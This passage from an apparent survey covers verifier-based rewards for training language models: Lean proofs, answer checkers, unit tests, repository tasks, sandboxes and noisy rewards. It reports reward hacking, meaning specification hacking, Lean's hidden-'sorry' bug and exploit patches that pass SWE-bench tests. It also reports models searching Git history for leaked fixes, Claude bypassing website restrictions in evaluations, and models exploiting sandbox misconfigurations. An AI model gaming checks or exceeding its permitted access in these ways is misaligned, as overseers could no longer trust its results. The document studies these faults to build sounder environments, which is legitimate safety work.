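EUREKA's model had no further training on proofs after its release, but DeepSeek may have used rewards from Lean to train it before then, so the results do not show that such rewards are unnecessary. The first attempt succeeded on 83.4% of 2,012 entries across eight benchmarks, and restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2%. Generating text took 86% of the running time and Lean's checks only 9%, so a proof assistant meets the condition that checking should take much less time than solving.

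EUREKA did worst on graduate-level probability, where it proved 354 of 450 statements. Of the other 96, 93 concerned objects that Mathlib does not yet define. Ganguly and colleagues think missing definitions account for most of the gap. A proof assistant's library therefore limits the areas of mathematics in which the assistant can readily supply rewards.

### One bit per proof

Lean either accepts or rejects a whole proof, so a policy that gets thirty-nine of forty tactics right can receive the same reward of 0 as one that writes nonsense. Lean's error messages are much more informative because they show which tactic failed and what remained to be proved at that point.

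*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) turns Lean's messages into rewards. If the whole proof succeeds, every tactic gets a reward of 1. If it fails, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and the tactic with the first error and all later ones get −0.1. The later tactics get this penalty even if Lean reports no error in them, because they continue an invalid proof.

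The method subtracts the group's average result from each tactic's reward and adds the difference to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token usually names the tactic (`have` or `exact`, for example) and so determines the kind of step that follows. For groups of eight rollouts, the advantages at those tokens are as follows:

| Position of the tactic | Two of eight proofs correct | No proof correct |
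|---|---|---|
| In a correct proof | 1.73 + 0.75 = +2.48 | – |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88 | −0.05 |
| In a failed proof, from the first error on | −0.58 − 0.35 = −0.93 | −0.10 |

The last column shows the method's main benefit. Even when every proof in a group fails, the policy still receives a signal that distinguishes valid steps from invalid ones. The signal is weak, however, and even valid steps get a negative advantage. One reason to keep the reward for valid steps small is that Lean can confirm that a step is logically sound but not that it brings the proof closer to completion.

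Kim and Yun tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter models, using 10,000 examples from STP, a dataset produced by a system in which a model invents its own conjectures. The table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts on miniF2F and on ProofNet, which contains undergraduate textbook exercises.

| Reward used in training | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet |
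|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The largest gain was 2.5 percentage points, or about six of the 244 problems in miniF2F's test set. One score fell slightly.

A control experiment by Kim and Yun also raises doubts about where the gain comes from. When they gave every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, which removes the information about where the error was, STP-Lean still solved 58.7% of miniF2F within 64 attempts. With 32 attempts, it solved 57.7%, compared with 57.1% for the full method. Some of the improvement on miniF2F therefore seems to come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic, regardless of what Lean reports about that tactic. On ProofNet, using the location of the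 error added about one point.

The size of a proof step can also change during training. *Reap* (2026) trains a 1.7-billion-parameter model by tree search inside Lean and finds that single actions come to combine several proof operations and calls to automatic solvers. A reward for each tactic would then cover increasingly large pieces of the proof and give less detailed feedback.

### Proofs that programs meet their specifications

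A theorem can also be about a program. In formal software verification, a specification defines correct behaviour, and a proof shows that the program meets it for every possible input, while tests can cover only some inputs. These proofs are laborious to write by hand. Tan (2026) notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that published projects often need three to ten lines of proof for each line of code.

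Lean can express such proofs, but some programming languages have verification built in. In Dafny, the programmer writes the specification next to the code. An automatic solver handles the routine logic, and the programmer adds hints only where it fails. In training, the Dafny verifier plays the same role as Lean's kernel, and the policy receives a reward when its program and hints pass.

Tan trained open models this way with GRPO on tasks adapted from a collection of programming problems. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the apparent progress was what Tan calls specification hacking, in which a policy satisfies a weak specification without writing the intended program. For example, if a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the verifier correctly accepts the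 proof. The specification should also require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

Tan removed vague and vulnerable tasks, then trained a policy that could see the verifier's messages and try again. Its pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because both the tasks and the training method changed, but they are a better measure of verified programming.

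Finding the proof is much less of an obstacle for later systems. EUREKA proved 188 of the 189 tasks in VERINA, a Lean benchmark of verified programs, and showed that the remaining one was false as stated because its specification lacked a necessary condition. In AlgoVeri, a benchmark that supplies only specifications, it wrote all 77 programs and proved them correct. It also proved 585 of 600 conditions in a third benchmark and refuted nine others. People who use such provers as a source of reward must now worry more about whether the specifications are right.

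### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so if the problem was mistranslated into that statement, the model is rewarded for proving the wrong thing. Such mistranslations are easy to overlook in formal mathematics.

Functions in Lean always return a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. Natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The claim "n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n" therefore seems true but is false, because 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1. Other claims become true by accident. For example, n − (n + 1) equals 0 for every natural number n in Lean, whereas for integers the result is −1. Division by zero also gives 0, as does the square root of a negative number.

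*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports an error caused by natural-number subtraction in a problem from the benchmark FormalMath. The problem defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that M is a proper subset of N, which is true because N contains every number in M (2, 5, 10 and so on) and also 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so when b is 1, 2 or 3, Lean replaces the negative value of b² − 4b with 0, and the formula gives 5. N then begins 5, 10, 17. This makes N a proper subset of M, the reverse of what the policy has to prove, so no rollout can earn the reward.

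Second, contradictory assumptions imply any statement. Suppose a theorem assumes that a number n is greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so the theorem holds even if its conclusion is 1 = 2. In Lean, the policy only has to derive the contradiction from the assumptions for the kernel to accept the proof.

Such contradictions can be hard to spot. One problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. The translation expressed "shortest" by assuming that no number smaller than N is a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period and the assumption can never hold. A policy could therefore prove this olympiad problem from the contradiction, without doing any combinatorics. The statement has since been corrected in CombiBench.

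A statement can also be true but too easy. In Harmonic's version of miniF2F, the exercise about the operation ∗ has become 2⁶ + 6² = 100. The arithmetic is the same, but the policy no longer has to apply the definition of ∗.

#### How common the errors are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for such problems and ran them on five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. The programs produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of them came with a mechanical proof of the defect, such as a counterexample.

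Most findings in the larger number are warnings, for example that a formula divides by something the program could not prove to be nonzero, so the number is not a count of wrong statements. The audit also covered 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks, so one defect may appear several times. Half of the proven defects are of one kind and come from one benchmark, ProverBench, where 199 findings concern statements that Lean would accept as true without proof. The audit also misses errors, because the programs cannot detect a statement that is sound but answers a different question.

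These defects distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with proven defects. Two provers had solved none of the original versions, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. When they compared ProofNet with a version in which people had repaired weakened statements, the repairs lowered the pass rates. In training, an impossible statement wastes rollouts, while a statement that is too easy rewards the policy for proofs that don't establish the intended result.

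Automatic translation appears accurate on easy material. *AI for Mathematics* reports that a system called Herald correctly translates more than 96% of the statements in miniF2F's validation set. At that rate, up to 40,000 of a million translations would be wrong. The measurement is also uncertain, because Herald uses a language model to translate the Lean code back into English for comparison, and the survey warns that this can miss subtle differences. Gupta and Joshi cover a pipeline that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Its precision is 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

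Formalizing unfamiliar mathematics takes even experts a long time. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a theorem by Peter Scholze, a team needed a month to translate just the statement of the key intermediate theorem, according to Tan.

Language models can help find errors, though they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems chosen for their known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Provers are also useful for this. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the project's agents were good at catching flawed formalizations. A quick disproof or a suspiciously short proof is a reason to read the statement again. Aristotle, for example, solved an Erdős problem with a trivial proof because the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős intended. Neither sign appears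 when the formal statement is true and hard to prove but still differs from the original.

### Faults in the checking, and their repairs

Even when the statement is correct, an environment can reward a proof that the kernel never checked. Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug involving `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem. When it found none, it could insert a hidden `sorry` without reporting an error. Lean would normally still warn about the `sorry` when it added the finished theorem to its records, but if a certain type of error came first, Lean stopped before that point and neither printed the warning nor added the theorem. Software that looked only for error messages would count the proof as a success.

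Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the bug in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any such loophole that increases their reward. These proofs show that a trained prover's output can trigger the bug, but they don't show that it learned to do so through training.

Another risk comes from `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a claim by compiling and running a program. The proof then depends on the compiler as well as the kernel, and people have used compiler bugs to prove contradictions. Environments can forbid the tactic or check which axioms (statements accepted without proof) a theorem relies on.

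A newer tool, Comparator, combines several of these precautions. EUREKA uses it to rebuild the original problem in a clean copy and confirm that the policy has not altered the statement or any definition it uses. Comparator then rejects any remaining `sorry` and all axioms except three standard ones, and rechecks the proof with the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that Comparator does not cover every fault, and recommend also using a repaired version of Lean.

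The `sorry` placeholder is also a risk, because Lean lets later proofs in the same file cite an unproved theorem as if it were established. A policy could earn its reward by citing the statement it was supposed to prove. The Lean 4 keyword `proof_wanted` states a theorem without making it available for citation.

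## Program execution as a source of reward

Most tasks have no formal statement for a proof assistant to check. A bug report, for example, does not include a formal definition of when the bug is fixed. The environment can still check an answer by running ordinary code, either its own code on the policy's answer or the policy's code on chosen inputs. Such checks cover only a few outputs, so they leave much more room for error than Lean's kernel does.

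### Comparing an answer with the key

A final-answer checker extracts the answer from the response, often from a marked box, removes formatting such as spaces and dollar signs, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the stored answer. If the stored answer is 1/2 and the policy answers 0.5, a checker that compares characters rejects the answer, while one that converts both to numbers accepts it. Expressions such as x + 1 and 1 + x cannot be converted to numbers, so some checkers use an algebra program to test whether their difference simplifies to zero.

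On mathematics, these checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers the checkers accept are right (precision), but that the checkers accept on average only 86% to 93% of right answers (recall). On general science questions, recall falls to between 35% and 58%.

How often correct answers are rewarded depends heavily on the checker. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that they were designed to handle. The lowest and third-highest scores came from two configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, and these configurations disagreed on half of the rewrites. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation, such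 as a full stop at the end of an answer, caused 93% of the failures. Conversions between fractions and decimals were a smaller problem, though one checker rejected a quarter of them.

These percentages don't estimate how many correct answers a training run would lose, because a policy produces some rewrites more often than others. Xin also invented 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare notation. Without them, the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%.

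One of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%, which is sensible for rounded decimals but not for whole numbers, such as the answer to a counting problem. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and rejected every one when the reference was smaller. It also crashed on unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3. Xin counts crashes separately from rejections, because a checker that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise appear to have caught them all.

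A language model can read unusual notation more flexibly than a rule-based checker, but it accepts wrong answers more often. Gupta and Joshi cite results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Fixing the punctuation rules therefore looks like a better first step than replacing the checker with a model.

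### Testing a function

For a programming problem, the environment runs the policy's function on chosen inputs and compares each output with the expected one. Each comparison is a unit test. Suppose the function should return the median of a list, and the tests expect 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 5 for [5]. A function that sorts the list and returns one middle element passes both tests, but it is wrong for [1, 2, 3, 4], whose median is 2.5.

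More tests catch more such errors. HumanEval is a benchmark of short Python functions. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that expanded its tests 80-fold, which lowered models' measured success by up to 19% to 29%. But extra tests can also be wrong. Researchers extended the tests of a similar benchmark, MBPP, and inspected programs that passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Only about half of those programs were actually wrong.

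A property test checks that a rule holds for many inputs instead of comparing one output with an expected value. For the median, one such rule is that reversing the list must not change the result. The function above breaks no such rule, so property tests supplement unit tests but do not replace them.

Tests can also give partial credit. The share of tests passed can rank eight programs that all fail at least one test and would otherwise form a zero-variance group. The danger is that the policy settles for passing the easy tests. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) guards against this. Its reward includes the pass rates for unit tests and property tests, each between 0 and 1, and a factor

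g(Y) = η + (1 − η)Y

controls how much credit for intermediate work a wrong answer keeps. If Y is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and η is set to 0.2, a wrong answer keeps a fifth of that credit. The weights ensure that a correct answer in the right format always scores higher than any wrong one.

Run time gives an even finer scale. An environment can require every test to pass and then reward the speed-up over a reference program, so a program twice as fast scores 2. The policy can then keep learning when all eight programs are correct, provided their speeds differ by more than the timing noise.

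### A repository task from commit to reward

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs. Repository tasks imitate this work by having a model attempt a change that a real project has already made. The project's history supplies the problem, a correct solution and the tests, so people can build such tasks in large numbers.

In an invented example, a date library rejects 29 February in leap years. A user reports that it refuses 29 February 2024, and the developers fix the bug and add a test for that date.

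1. The environment builder finds the fix in the project's history and separates the change to the program, called the reference patch, from the new tests.
2. The builder restores the project to its last commit (saved version) before the fix and installs the other software it needs.
3. The builder runs all the tests with and without the reference patch. The test for 2024 fails without it and passes with it. Another test, which checks that the library rejects 29 February 2023, passes both times.
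4. The policy receives the old version and the user's report, but neither the reference patch nor the new test. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code.
5. When the policy stops, the environment applies its changes to a clean copy of the old version, adds the hidden test and runs both tests.
6. The reward is 1 if the failing test now passes and the passing test still passes.

The test that must keep passing prevents the policy from fixing one thing by breaking another. The table shows how four possible patches would fare.

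| Rule in the policy's patch | 2024 test | 2023 test | Reward | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Fails | Passes | 0 | No |
| Accept 29 February in every year | Passes | Fails | 0 | No |
| Accept it if the year is divisible by 4 | Passes | Passes | 1 | No, 2100 is not a leap year |
| Accept it under the full calendar rule | Passes | Passes | 1 | Yes |

The last two patches get the same results on the tests. A good programmer would know about 2100, but a policy rewarded by these two tests gets no extra reward for handling it.

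### Checking the final state

Some tasks, such as configuring a server from the command line or moving a meeting in a calendar, don't produce a patch to test. The policy can complete them in many valid ways, so the environment checks the final state rather than the sequence of actions. For the meeting, it would check that the calendar has one meeting at the new time and none at the old one, and that every other entry is unchanged.

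OpenEnv is an open-source interface for reinforcement learning environments. The training program calls `reset()` to start an episode and `step()` to submit an action, and `step()` returns an observation, a reward and whether the episode is over (Agentic AI Foundation, *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv*, 2026). Calendar Gym, an environment from the company Turing, uses this interface. Agents completed about 90% of its tasks when the instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when the instructions described the calendars in ordinary language.

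A final-state check can also be too narrow. In another OpenEnv environment, the model had to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Checks on the drawing's structure rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model had not learned to draw the pelican.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested the graders of Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific outputs such as fitted parameters. Rajan corrupted correct outputs in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran the graders on the results. Of 40 graders, 35 rejected every output that was clearly wrong beyond their stated precision. Four allowed too large an error, and one checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks when other required values were missing. An AI agent that spent up to an hour on each task trying to pass with a wrong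 answer had failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with faulty graders. Because attacks and deliberate corruption find different faults, a builder who tries only one will miss some.

### The sandbox

Environments that run code written by a language model need a sandbox, an isolated computer system that keeps the code from doing damage outside it. The sandbox is often a container, a lightweight package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a strict version: a disposable container with no network connection, in which the policy uses an account without administrator rights.

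The sandbox also needs time limits, because a program with an endless loop would otherwise hold up training. A program that runs out of time should normally get a reward of 0, but a rollout should not get 0 because the environment failed. In one project that trained a model to paint with code, the scoring service sometimes timed out and returned 0, as if the painting were bad. Sergio Paniego, an OpenEnv maintainer, changed the code to leave those rollouts out of the group. In GRPO, if all eight rollouts in a group are correct but the scoring service fails on one, a reward of 0 gives that correct rollout an advantage of −2.65.

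Repeatability requires fixed versions of all software and fixed random seeds. Even with these fixed, some tests pass or fail by chance, depending on the clock or the order in which processes finish. If a test passes a correct patch 90% of the time, the chance that it fails at least one of eight correct patches is 57%. Builders can find many of these tests by running every test several times on the reference patch.

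Finally, the policy must not be able to read or change the tests that score it. If it can read them, it can write a program that recognizes their inputs and returns the expected outputs, and if it can edit them, it doesn't need to write a working program. The environment should therefore keep the tests elsewhere until the policy has finished, then score the result in a clean copy, as in step 5 above.

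A live internet connection weakens most of these protections. The policy may find the published fix online, its actions can affect real people, and websites may change between rollouts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

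Two weeks later, on 23 October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced stronger containment for training and evaluating the company's most advanced models, including offline environments. The change followed a series of incidents, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). Both companies acted for safety reasons. Offline environments also give more repeatable rewards, but builders must supply copies of any websites a task needs.

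Sandboxes still need monitoring after their outside connection is cut. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported on a search through records of recent evaluations. In the evaluations that used its sandbox tools, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. It did find that models had exploited mistakes in the sandboxes' configuration, though without compromising any outside system. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

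### How often wrong patches pass

Even in a perfect sandbox, the reward is only as good as the tests. Rajan measured how often tests accept a wrong patch in SWE-bench Verified, a set of repository tasks that people had checked for quality. The audit covered 49 tasks from Django, a web framework, and Astropy, an astronomy library.

For each task, Rajan asked a language model, the attacker, for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan gave the attacker the user's report, the tests that had to start passing, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, so that it could avoid copying the real fix. Rajan ran the patches in the task's container and compared those that passed with the reference patch. Some were the reference patch written differently. For the rest, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran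 the script on both patches to see whether the results differed.

The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, produced passing patches for 14 tasks. On three of them, its only passing patches were the real fix, so 11 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the real fix. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs.

| Attacker | Differs on any input tried | Differs on an input the report describes |
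|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The right-hand column is the better guide to serious errors. Two correct patches can differ on an unusual input that the report does not mention, so a difference is not always a fault. But the scripts tried only a few inputs and could have missed real faults. The rates also depend on the attacker, so 57.8% describes these tests when Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacks them. A policy in training normally sees neither the tests nor part of the answer, but it can make many more attempts.

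Rajan also asked whether models in general do better on tasks with weak tests. Across 134 submissions to the public leaderboard, success was 28.6 percentage points higher on the tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all tasks on which the attacker could pass the tests in any way, including with the real fix. Most of the gap therefore seems to arise because some tasks are easier to pass, whether with an exploit or a real fix, and not because weak tests inflate scores. Combining three runs of the attacker left some evidence of a modest additional effect from weak tests.

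#### Wrong patches in training data

Attack rates show what the tests allow, but not what they have rewarded in practice. To find that out, Rajan examined SWE-smith, a public collection of 5,016 rollouts used to fine-tune a coding model. The collection includes only rollouts whose patches passed the tests.

Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the correct fixes by running both. The results differed on at least one input for 60.7% of the patches, and for 19.4% they differed on an input mentioned in the task description. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 19.4% and judged 60 patches, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of the output. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and found 32 more, so the rate is 6.4% if both models must call a patch wrong and 10.5% if one is enough. No person checked these judgements. The sample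 left out patches identical to the correct fix, about 7% of those Rajan could extract, so the rate among all rewarded patches would be slightly lower.

Some of the wrong fixes returned prepared answers for the tests' inputs. Others solved only part of the problem or removed a security check. The same method found that 5.4% of rewarded patches were wrong in a second collection, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection from Nvidia. These rates are far below the attack rates, but even at 2.3%, more than 200 of every 10,000 rewarded patches are wrong.

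The share of passing patches found to be wrong can depend heavily on what counts as wrong. On DeepSWE, a 2026 coding benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, or 0.9%. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The audits covered different models and attempts, but Rajan's data suggest another reason for the gap. About 40% of the 1,344 patches gave a different result from the reference on a stated requirement, but Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if three model reviews agreed. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about which differences matter, and running the code cannot settle that.

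### Repairing the tests

When an audit finds a wrong patch that passes the existing tests, the obvious repair is to add a test that the correct patch passes and the wrong one fails. In the date library, for example, the wrong patch might accept 29 February in every year divisible by 4.

| Proposed test | Correct patch | Wrong patch | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 29 February 2100 | Passes | Fails | Blocks the wrong patch |
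| Accept 29 February 2100 | Fails | Passes | Rejects correct work |
| Accept 29 February 2096 | Passes | Passes | Blocks nothing |

Language models often write tests of the last two kinds. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write repair tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on the correct patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. The causes included a wrong file path and an assertion that the function should do the opposite of what its documentation described. If a builder had added the failing tests without checking them, the environment would not have rewarded the correct patches.

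A language-model judge did not catch the problem reliably. It often said that a test blocked the incorrect patch. Running the tests could settle 61 of these verdicts, and the judge was right in 31. In 14, the test failed on the correct patch, and in 16 it passed on both patches. In one version of the procedure, the judge reported that seven of eight faulty tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

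This is simple to fix, because the environment already has the correct patch and can check that each new test passes on it and fails on the wrong one. With this check, Rajan's later system produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith. For the other 34, no test met both conditions.

Passing these checks shows only that a test blocks one known wrong patch. For the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2, maintainers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 original tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.1 had far fewer faulty tasks, 2 out of 62. In one of them, a proof passed after a custom tactic switched off part of Lean's kernel check. Tools such as Comparator are meant to prevent this kind of fault.

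### Tests that reject correct work

Stricter tests can also make an environment worse. Developers write tests for their own fix, so the tests may depend on choices that aren't in the bug report. Suppose the developers of the date library also changed its error message and tested the exact wording. A policy that implements the calendar rule correctly would fail unless it happened to use the same words.

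Tests that reject correct solutions are common in at least some difficult tasks. OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified and, according to Rajan, found that at least 59.4% rejected correct solutions. Tasks that reject correct work look hard, so they are more likely to appear in such a sample, and the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. A later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench Pro were broken.

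The reference patch can itself be flawed. In 15 of the harmless differences that Rajan found in SWE-smith, the policy's patch followed the task description more closely than the reference did. Developers also sometimes combine unrelated changes in one patch. In two Open-SWE-Traces tasks, the tests checked only the unrelated changes, so a patch that ignored the reported problem could still earn a reward of 1.

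Builders can make tests less likely to reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones by running them on several independent correct solutions and some wrong ones. If a correct solution fails because a test checks for something the task description doesn't mention, builders must either add that requirement to the description or remove the check. Running only the reference patch won't reveal this problem, because the tests were written to fit that patch.

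### Solutions left in the repository

A correct set of tests is also of little use if the policy can find the developers' solution, because it can copy that solution and pass every test without solving the problem. This is easy to overlook with Git, the system that most software projects use to record their history. When a builder copies a project and resets it to an old version, the later versions, including the fix, can remain in Git's storage unless the builder deletes them, even if they no longer appear in the normal history.

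Gui tested whether models look for such leftovers when none exist. Nine models each had three attempts at each of 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux operating system. Gui removed all later versions and blocked the network. The models could read the code and propose a fix but could not change any files.

Nearly every model searched for the answer at some point. Typically, a model first tried to solve the problem, then looked through the project's history for a later fix. Some went on to search Git's internal storage or the rest of the computer. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8. Its only flagged action was inspecting installed packages in a task about a build failure, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Models searched for the answer more often on tasks where their rewards varied widely between runs, and Gui takes that variation as a sign of difficulty.

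Gui attributes the models' habit to training environments that leaked their solutions. This is plausible, since training would reward a search that found the fix, but the study included no model training. The models could also have learned from ordinary text about programming that a project's later versions often contain the answer. The ban on changing files may have encouraged searching too, because the models could not try out their own fixes. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the later versions left in place and one with them removed, and compare how often each searches in a clean environment.

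## What happens to training when the checker is wrong

The number of mistakes an audit finds in a checker is a poor guide to how much they will damage a training run. Some policies learn almost as well when the checker gives reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions. In other runs, a mistake that is rare at first eventually destroys the policy's ability to do the task. Much of the difference comes from whether the policy can learn to trigger the mistake.

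### Random errors shrink the signal

A checker has two error rates. The false-positive rate, a, is the probability that it accepts a wrong response, and the false-negative rate, b, is the probability that it rejects a right one. Suppose the errors are random, so that a is the same for every wrong response and b is the same for every right one. A right response then earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

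J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A response whose correct reward is r* (1 or 0) receives a + J · r* on average, where J is 1 for a perfect checker. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant a and leaves a signal J times as large as a perfect checker would give.

If a checker has a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, then J = 0.7. When 40 of 100 rollouts are right, it accepts 36 of those and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, so the mean reward is 0.48. Right rollouts score 0.42 above the mean on average, and wrong ones score 0.28 below it. With a perfect checker, these distances would be 0.6 and 0.4, so the checker's errors shrink both to 70% of their full size.

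GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong rollouts equal to J/σ. In the example above, σ barely changes, but it has a larger effect when right rollouts are rare. If the pass rate is 2%, the same checker accepts about 22 of every 100 rollouts, and only about two of those are right. In a very large group, the gap falls to about a quarter of what a perfect checker would give.

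If the false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0.5, J is 0 and the reward is random, so the updates have no consistent direction. J is also 0 for a checker that accepts 90% of right responses and 90% of wrong ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.5, J is −0.1. Wrong responses then get more reward on average than right ones, and training makes them more common.

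Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping test results. The model started at 12.8% accuracy. The table gives the average of five runs for each setting.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
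| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicts the direction of learning well. The theory also predicts that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy if training lasts long enough, so noise changes only the speed of learning. These runs stopped while the noisy ones were still behind, so they do not test that claim. The claim also assumes no penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the policy. With such a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, and extra steps may never close the gap.

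The two settings with J = 0.3 differ because false positives harmed training more here than false negatives did. The formula J/σ may explain why. For a problem with a pass rate of 13%, about where the model started, σ is 0.19 if the checker rejects 70% of right answers and 0.44 if it accepts 70% of wrong ones, so learning should start more than twice as fast in the first case. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result on how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but by that result the setting without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse.

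### How much noise a policy tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that every correct rollout on those problems got 0 and every incorrect one got 1. With 40% of problems reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 still peaked at 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. With 50% reversed (J = 0), training failed.

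The reported starting score of 5% makes the noisy run look better than it was. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured 64.6% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B before any reinforcement learning in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Much of the rise from 5% therefore probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form, which even a very noisy reward can teach. If the true starting point was closer to 64.6%, the noise reduced the improvement by about a third.

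Tolerance for wrong rewards also depends on the model. With rewards reversed on 30% of questions, J is 0.4, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 fell to 0. Lv and colleagues attribute this to its weaker reasoning, since it also learned less than the Qwen models from correct rewards. J describes only the checker, so it cannot predict differences between models.

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on single rollouts only to slow training. Another study, reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, found that errors on single rollouts did more damage than errors on whole groups. Flipping up to 15% of groups left the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One reason may be that when the checker rejects every rollout in a group of correct rollouts, the rewards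 have zero variance and do no harm, whereas when it rejects only one, that rollout gets a large penalty.

### Errors with a pattern

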